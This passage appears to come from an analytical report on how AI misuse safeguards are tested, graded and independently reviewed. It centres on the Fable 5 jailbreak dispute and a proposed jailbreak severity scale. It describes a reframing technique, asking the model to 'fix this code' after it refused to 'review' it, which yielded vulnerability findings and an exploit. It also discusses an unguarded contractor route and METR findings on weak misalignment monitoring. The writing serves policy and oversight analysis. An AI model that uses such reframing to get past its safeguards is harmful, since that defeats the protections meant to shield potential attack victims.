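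Even this retest can't show how hard it is to find a new technique. Someone has to search again from scratch to learn that, preferably with the same hours and access as the people who found the original jailbreak. Access made a visible difference with Astra. OpenAI's own red-teamers, many of whom could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks. Four private organisations that got feedback on blocking decisions found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The criteria may explain part of the gap, but a reader who saw only the outsiders' result would overestimate Astra's strength compared with what OpenAI's own team found.

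### When to test again

The AI Security Institute proposed five steps, which include a plan for regular reassessment, so strong test results without such a plan would not be enough. But "regularly" does not specify an interval, so the developer chooses one, and a fixed schedule is a poor guide to when to retest because a classifier can change overnight.

The alternative is to name the events that require a new test. The contents list of METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template for developers' safety policies, includes a heading for reassessment after material changes. For misuse safeguards, such changes could include a new model used with the old classifiers, a retrained probe, a looser policy or a new product. A new kind of attack should also require a new test, even though the system has not changed.

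The developers' promises are mostly about responding to known jailbreaks. OpenAI promises to reproduce, fix and retest reported jailbreaks, and it keeps running automated attacks after launch. It also reran old jailbreaks before releasing Astra and has a team on call around the clock. Anthropic promises to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. These commitments are useful, but none obliges either company to have outsiders test the safeguards again after changing them.

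A developer that updates its classifiers every day, like the hypothetical one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, could hardly commission an outside test of every version. It could instead ask outsiders to test the updating process by attacking the system for several weeks while the updates continue, and recording whether each new jailbreak takes longer to find than the last. It could also reserve a full retest for the last large change before a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without such a retest because a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version.

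## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Testers and a developer can disagree about whether the same jailbreak matters. In June 2026, a disagreement of this kind took Anthropic's two most capable models offline for almost three weeks. The people involved largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether its safeguards had failed.

### How the Fable 5 dispute unfolded

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Shortly afterwards Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives and claimed to have got round the model's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into answering despite its refusals, but that the strongest protections are classifiers that run separately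 from the model. A true jailbreak, in Anthropic's view, would have to get past those classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

The stray answers may have come from Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over from Fable 5 on sensitive topics. An outsider can't easily check, because Anthropic has the logs.

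The second claim came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

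There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

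The next day David Sacks, who co-chairs a presidential advisory council on science and technology, gave the administration's account on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Anthropic then spent two weeks working with the government and Amazon on a fix. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

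The order is weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had widened foreign access to Mythos. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, although Sacks denied any connection. The jailbreak may have prompted an order that officials were already inclined to issue.

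### What Amazon's researchers had found

Amazon does not appear to have published its report. The fullest public description is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the patches.

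Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to search for flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. That code may well be similar to Moussouris's test scripts, since an obvious way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. Anthropic's earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order, mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and no exploit.

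Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Much of this account comes only from Anthropic:

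| Statement | Who made it | Other public support |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 refused to review the code but agreed to fix it | Moussouris | Anthropic describes the technique in similar terms |
| Less capable models can find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic | About 100 security professionals said the same of such models in general, but most had not read the report |
| Every model tried could reproduce the exploit | Anthropic | None |
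| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | None |
| The US testing body CAISI finds the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic | None from CAISI itself |
| Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Sacks | An unnamed official says that efforts to get the model pulled failed |

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* overstates what Anthropic said about CAISI when it states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic wrote only that CAISI's researchers had tested both sets of safeguards and agreed that they were strong. That could be true even if CAISI never measured how often the new classifier stopped this technique.

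Amazon has said almost nothing beyond a spokesperson's comment to reporters that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem, but outsiders can't tell whether its researchers agree with Anthropic's interpretation of their work.

Moussouris is the closest to an independent witness. In an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026), she says that Anthropic isn't paying her, but Anthropic did choose her. Her account covers what the researchers did, not how other models performed on the same tasks. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests in July, which Fable 5 withstood, support the broader claim that its safeguards were strong, but they provide little evidence about requests to fix code.

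### The safety margin, and three kinds of jailbreak

Fable 5 refused to review the code because Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests. A classifier can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic sets it to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests it blocks the "safety margin", and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

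In a hypothetical example, a coding assistant gets a million requests a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A wider margin raises the share of harmful requests blocked from 90% to 99%, and the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.1% to 1%. The developer then blocks nine more harmful requests a day and about 9,000 more harmless ones. The Resilient Cyber article describes a real case of a harmless request being blocked. Its author was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when the system switched him to Opus 4.8.

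Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they get through the margin of behaviour it blocks as a precaution. A minor jailbreak unlocks only behaviour inside this margin, which is very unlikely to do harm. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks get past the margin to the behaviour Anthropic is trying to prevent. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, as minor.

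Moussouris wouldn't call it a jailbreak. She argues that finding, fixing and testing are what defenders do every day, so the model did its job and nobody bypassed anything. Sacks argued that the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's hacking abilities had been breached, and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Moussouris, Sacks and Anthropic could all accept the same description of the prompts and the output, but they judge different things. Moussouris judges the request, Anthropic judges how useful the output was to an attacker, and Sacks judges what else the same bypass might allow.

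Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the flaws it tested, but it doesn't address Sacks's fear that "fix this code" would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. The test code contained known or planted flaws, and if those were easy, any decent model would find them. To check this, a tester could give Fable 5 code containing the harder flaws, make the same request with the safeguards on, and count how many it patched. Neither Anthropic nor the administration has described a test like this. Anthropic's label of "minor" would be well supported if the classifiers stopped the model on the difficult code. If they didn't, the jailbreak would be serious, even though its finders happened to try it on easy code.

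The safety margin also makes counts of jailbreaks misleading. According to Anthropic, other public models could find these vulnerabilities without any bypass. Finding them with GPT-5.5 therefore involved no jailbreak, while finding them with Fable 5, which at first refused, did. A developer that blocks more requests may therefore collect more jailbreak reports than one that blocks fewer, even if its model gives attackers no more help.

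The fix widened the margin further. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the first, at least for the exact technique, and right about the second, since Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure comes from replaying one known technique, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

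### A proposed scale

Officials reportedly wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published the same month by Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the department that issued the order. If every model can be jailbroken somehow, the existence of a jailbreak is a poor reason to withdraw a model, and governments and developers need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

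Early in July, Anthropic published a draft of such a method, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 means that the output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts. Output that an expert has to sift for the few useful parts scores lower.
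- **Breadth:** how many distinct targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. If it works on a single vulnerability, it scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack. This concerns skill at prompting AI models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score.

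The grader adds the four scores, and the sum determines one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a standard database attack taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

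Graders may raise the level given by the total score at their discretion but never lower it. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on each, even though the first might have uncovered an unknown, critical flaw in very widely used software. Anthropic lists this as a case for raising the level, along with jailbreaks that will take a long time to fix and those that become worse when combined with others.

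The rule also stops a developer from arguing for a lower grade when the result is awkward, but it doesn't constrain the scores themselves. Capability gain matters far more than the other scores because a zero there ends the grading at once. The prompt in Amazon's technique was three words long, so the technique would presumably score high on ease and discoverability, though the extra manual steps would count against it somewhat. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The whole grade then depends on a comparison that Anthropic ran itself.

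A technique can score 0 for discoverability because finding it takes months of specialist work, or because a trusted person found it and is keeping it secret. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, but someone else could still find the same technique. Two developers with equally weak safeguards could also get different grades because only one persuaded the finder to stay quiet.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

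Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in very widely used logging software. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large and the jailbreak would be rated severe. A jailbreak that led a model to produce the same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

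Judging a jailbreak by what it adds beyond existing tools is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. Blocking something that any scanner can do wastes engineers' time and probably makes the model more annoying for defenders. Clymer and colleagues make a similar comparison in their safety case, where they measure the risk a model adds against the risk without it.

The same rule makes severity a bad measure of whether safeguards work. A jailbreak's grade can fall because another company has released a more capable model, even if the safeguards haven't changed. If a developer reports ten critical jailbreaks one year and two the next, its classifiers may have improved, or other companies may have released models with the capabilities those classifiers guard. Readers could tell which had happened if the developer re-graded last year's ten against this year's baseline. They would also need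 the date of each grade and a plain description of what the jailbreak unlocked.

Scoring each jailbreak against the previous model can also miss a gradual rise in capability. Suppose five developers release models in turn, each slightly better at hacking than the last, and testers jailbreak all five. Each jailbreak gets a low score for capability gain because the model offers an attacker only a little more than the one before it. By the fifth release an attacker can do far more than before the first, but none of the scores reflects the total increase. Anthropic's comparison for the Amazon report has this problem to some extent, since five of the eight models Anthropic names are its own earlier releases.

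Someone also has to decide which tools belong in the baseline. It seems fair to include what other models do for anyone who asks, but if the baseline also included what they do when jailbroken, the developer with the weakest safeguards would lower the severity grades of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 very cheap to jailbreak, so anything a jailbroken Grok can do would then add nothing to the severity of a jailbreak on another model.

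A jailbreak's severity grade can also rise after it is reported. A technique known to only one researcher may score low, but it becomes more severe once somebody posts it. A technique that unlocked little in an older model may also unlock much more in its successor, so the original grade needs revisiting at the next release.

Anthropic's policy on what to block uses the same baseline. The policy, published with the scale, divides hacking requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. Finding vulnerabilities is low-risk if other widely available models can find them too, and high-risk otherwise, so the boundary between the two moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. Fixing simple flaws is benign, and developing exploits is high-risk. The Amazon researchers' request was therefore benign under the policy, but the one exploit they obtained arguably falls into the high-risk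 group, which Anthropic means to block, even though Haiku 4.5 could have written it.

### Developers as their own graders

In most jailbreak programmes, the developer decides how serious a finding is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade against rubrics the finder can't see, that these rubrics differ between companies, and that companies benefit from giving low grades. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside attack, and each universal jailbreak they acknowledge undermines that claim. A written record of a serious flaw could also help someone sue them for negligence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, yet he and Barton-Cooper write that companies still contest the severity of findings and set the timetable for fixes on their own. Users of the forum Hacker News similarly complained that participants in OpenAI's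 GPT-5.5 biology bounty had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work.

The events of June probably strengthened developers' incentive not to call a jailbreak serious, because they now know that one reported jailbreak can cost them weeks of sales.

None of this shows that Anthropic graded the Amazon report wrongly. A rival or government laboratory with the report could repeat the comparison with other models, because it is specific enough and the models it names are available to customers. An independent repeat would be valuable evidence, since Anthropic had two models offline and a strong incentive to give the report a low grade.

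Developers can reasonably reply that publishing a rubric could help attackers. For a biological weapon, the grader's checklist of key facts is close to a list of what an attacker needs to know, and publishing it would be reckless. Published rubrics also encourage the kind of gaming seen in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. But general criteria, such as the four axes and their thresholds, reveal much less than the checklist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for enough detail that an expert in the field could tell whether a submission qualifies. In biology, that much detail might come uncomfortably close to the checklist, and a developer could reasonably show the most specific parts only to an outside reviewer.

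The other reply is that the developer knows its system best. It has the logs, can see which classifier fired, and can run the unguarded model for comparison. This mattered in Pliny's case, where the company could see which model had written each answer. This knowledge is a good reason for the developer to supply the evidence, but a weaker reason for it to decide how serious a jailbreak is, since an outsider could grade the same logs.

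Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that finders be able to appeal to an independent expert, who would apply the published rubric. A developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership and would have to include each such case in published totals, which would make habitual under-grading visible.

The Fable 5 dispute illustrates the risk of letting one side choose that expert. Anthropic brought in Moussouris, who is highly qualified: she serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have made things worse. An expert chosen by one side during a dispute is unlikely to settle it, so both sides would have to agree on the expert, or at least on how to choose one, before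 anyone knows the finding.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside organisation to assess jailbreak reports from all developers by one standard, with specialists checking the answers, as part of a clearing house for such reports. A single standard would also address the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic mean different things by "universal". The organisation would need the developers' cooperation, because measuring capability gain properly requires access to the model with its safeguards off.

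Resilient Cyber similarly objects to the scale itself, arguing that companies lack credibility when they own the standard that grades them. It would prefer that an industry-wide body take over the work, most naturally OWASP, a software-security organisation. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the article's author is a founding member of that project. The article also warns against relying too heavily on any score. CVSS scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected system is, and the American government recently stopped using them to set deadlines for repairs. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with access to a company's production systems pose very different risks even if the technique is the same.

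Anthropic has already addressed some of these objections for cyber jailbreaks. Its criteria are public, and when Fable 5 returned, it opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting them. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Anthropic still assigns the grade, but a finder who thinks it is too low can eventually say so publicly. Participants in the biology programme need permission to do that.

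### Since July

The idea has spread since the summer, though no common standard seems to be in force yet. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum was proposing a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and how easily an attacker can deploy the jailbreak. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its version is more likely to be widely used than one company's draft, but it is open to the same objection about companies owning the standard.

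Developers have started to report results by severity, each using its own terms, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic did for Fable 5.1. Anthropic stated that it had no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. If "critical" means CJS-4, that statement would be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks at CJS-3.

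## How independent the testers and reviewers are

Companies use "independent" for people as different as a bounty hunter who has never spoken to anyone at the company and a reviewer with a desk in its office. A reader can learn more by asking who selected the tester, who pays, who sets the questions, what access the tester has, who can edit or delay the report, and whether the tester's future work depends on the result.

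| | Bounty hunters | Contracted firms | Government institutes | Embedded reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | Themselves, though the developer often vets applicants | The developer | The state, but the developer usually decides whether they get in before release | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer, for successes | The developer, usually for time | Taxpayers | Varies; donors fund METR |
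| Who sets the questions | The developer | Mostly the developer | The institute, sometimes with test requests from the developer | The reviewer, within an agreed scope |
| Access | Mostly a customer's | A customer's, or some view of the safeguards' inner workings | The same, sometimes with the exact policies | Internal documents, staff and unreleased models |
| Who controls the report | The developer, where there is an NDA | Usually the developer, in its system card | The institute or the developer, depending on the test | The reviewer, but the developer can redact |
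| Does future work depend on the result? | Hardly | Yes, through repeat business | Access to the next model may | Yes, through continued access |

Bounty hunters have the least reason to please a developer, since few have a relationship with it to protect. But the developer writes the questions and decides whether the hunters succeeded. An embedded reviewer has more freedom over what to examine, but also has much more to lose if the developer ends the arrangement.

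A developer that controls what gets reported can distort the evidence even when every tester is honest. Suppose a developer hires three firms, and each independently has a 50% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in the time allowed. The chance that at least one firm finds none is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%, so a developer that published only its best result would usually have a truthful null result to report. There is no evidence that any developer does this, but readers can rule it out only if the developer lists everyone it has hired before any results come in. OpenAI leaves itself to judge which outside findings are relevant enough to publish. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it wrote that it reports them in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

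### How a developer picks its testers

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's own staff usually decide first which risks a red-teaming campaign should prioritise, because they have seen early test results and know what the model is likely to be good at. They then look for testers with matching expertise. For GPT-4, OpenAI wanted expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on disinformation and bias.

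OpenAI also chooses which version of the model the testers attack and writes their instructions. Some instructions are open-ended, while others specify the threats to test and the reporting format. After the campaign, OpenAI determines which of the testers' examples violate its policies. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders and the company may disagree about what counts as acceptable behaviour.

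OpenAI gives several reasons for using outside testers. They find risks its staff missed, get past defences, and know things about chemistry or regional politics that its staff don't. They also reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". That last reason is only partly convincing. An outside chemist probably owns no shares in OpenAI and has no launch date to meet, so she can report bad news more freely than an employee. But OpenAI chose her, told her where to look and will decide what her findings mean.

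In OpenAI's defence, someone has to choose a starting point, and a tester who knew nothing about the model's new abilities would waste much of a short testing window. But if testers start from the staff's priorities, nobody may look at a risk the staff didn't think of. Open-ended testing helps with this, and OpenAI says it sets up its work with independent laboratories so that they apply their own methods and reach their own conclusions.

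Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access to a model gives red-teamers with research or business interests a head start on their rivals. They treat this as a matter of fairness, but it also affects independence, because the developer can give early access to someone else next time. They also want people outside the company to set thresholds for red-teaming, which would remove at least one decision from the developer's control.

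The developer can also choose which risks outsiders assess. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version to examine for some risks, such as those from models acting autonomously. It has not disclosed any outside assessment of its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented example of outsiders assessing evidence that a developer gathered itself. The reviews described here cover misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) and models that automate AI research. None of them concerns misuse, but a reviewer of misuse safeguards could work in much the same way.

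For its first review, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the full report, so METR could comment on what the company had cut from the public version. Readers of the public version can't judge whether the visible cuts matter.

The next review was less favourable. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then wrote an updated review that took into account Anthropic's planned changes to the report. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them. If it had published only the second, readers would not have learned that Anthropic's original argument was inadequate.

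In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public evidence would conclude.

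Whether a reviewer agreed with a conclusion is therefore a poor summary of the review. A developer could truthfully announce that METR agreed the risk was low and still omit nearly everything useful in METR's review. The same could easily happen with misuse, since a reviewer might think a model's classifiers are poor but agree that few people will build weapons with the model, because it isn't much help.

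METR published two more documents on 5 November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens by explaining that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

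METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but the more evidence a developer removes, the more readers have to rely on the reviewer's word, and so on the reviewer's independence. Reviews of misuse safeguards would probably have even more evidence redacted, because describing what a classifier misses would help attackers as well as competitors.

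### Reviews of misuse safeguards

Misuse safeguards don't seem to have had a comparable series of outside reviews, although developers have published documents that outsiders could review. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, Anthropic tried to show that it had met its own standard of being "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The standard has seven criteria, but Anthropic acknowledges that the overall requirement has several reasonable interpretations and that a precise target is hard to identify.

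A reviewer would first have to decide what "persistent" means. If it means a week of effort by an amateur, the 2025 bounty results might be enough, but not if it means six months of effort by a small team. The reviewer could then ask for what a system card usually leaves out, such as rejected bounty reports, the hours each expert worked and how many real users the monitoring caught.

SecureBio, which works on biological risks, has published a report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. This may be the closest thing to such a review, because Anthropic's case on biological weapons depends partly on its safeguards.

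A reviewer might find gaps in safeguards that an attacker wouldn't, such as one Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to rate a model's answers, and about 50,000 people had access.

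During those eleven months, bounty hunters were attacking the classifiers on other routes, which could not have revealed that this one was open. A reviewer could have found the open route by asking for a list of every way to reach the model and checking which safeguards ran on each. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside audit of a risk report but had not done so.

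The August report contains a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A company's own model may well catch errors, but its review can't replace an outsider's because the company trained it.

### Reviewers inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators and giving them access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. The agreements that followed differ a good deal, and most don't cover misuse.

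| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Misuse safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, so far on misalignment and automated research | Not so far |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Evaluation, red-teaming, alignment and model safeguards | Yes |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | No |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | No |
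| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, and probably a test of monitors | No |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No |

METR's team at Anthropic has six members. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports. It can't veto them, a point that *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also emphasises. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish. SecureBio's work probably touches on misuse, given its field, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify its scope.

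Besides ruling out equity, Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial condition, since it reported about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026. Its operational independence is harder to judge because the METR team works in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

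Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is the only one of these agreements whose announcement explicitly includes testing safeguards, though it refers to "model safeguards" in general and not specifically to safeguards against misuse. But Accenture's position is more awkward because it also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models. That doesn't make its testers dishonest, and the work may give them a good idea of how companies use AI. But it matters whether the testers can publish a bad result without permission from the people who sell the deployments.

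OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. The first assessments cover only models during training and internal use, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the work includes "safeguards", which could easily mislead a reader interested in misuse, because these safeguards protect OpenAI from its own models. The assessors won't check whether a customer can get help with a weapon.

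The terms also vary among the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

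This last rule could matter if anyone adopts it for misuse reviews. Much of what an outsider would want to know isn't written down, such as whether staff expect the classifiers to withstand attacks or whether the developer cut testing short to meet a launch date, but an employee may mention it in conversation. Under Apollo's terms, the developer could keep the remark out of the report, but readers would at least learn that the developer had refused to confirm something.

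According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. This is purely review work, and a similar six weeks on OpenAI's jailbreak tests would be very useful. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run that OpenAI has agreed to open up. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

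NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad OpenAI is doing it at all. A month earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

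### Government testers and the law

Government institutes can publish in their own name, and in more detail than contracted firms usually do. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they were then called, released a joint technical report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests, including tests of the safeguards. The report includes the instructions for the automated grader in the American institute's safeguard tests, so anyone can check what counted as a failure.

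Developers can refuse government testing institutes early access, as Anthropic did to the British institute with Mythos 5.1, so an institute that expects to ask again has some reason to be tactful. Each institute also answers to its government. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June, so any CAISI verdict on that model, harsh or mild, would not have looked entirely disinterested.

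Outside testers would not need to be tactful with companies if they had a legal right to test, but the main rules don't give them one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside testers. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models promise to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests.

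The Code lets a company skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. A company can also skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the company must explain its choice of evaluator or justify having none. Signatories also promise some outside evaluators free access for research after release. But the company still chooses the evaluators, and the Code doesn't specifically require outsiders to attack the finished product with its misuse safeguards on.

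California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their mitigations. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much they involved third-party evaluators. A company that involved none could comply by saying so. The disclosure is still useful because a customer or journalist can then ask why.

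A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework. Thirty days would be a long time compared with recent pre-release tests, but the public can't tell whether government testers use it to attack misuse safeguards.

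Anthropic also mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the same accord. If they do, a company can keep the pledge without letting any of its embedded assessors examine its misuse safeguards.

### Close access and dependence

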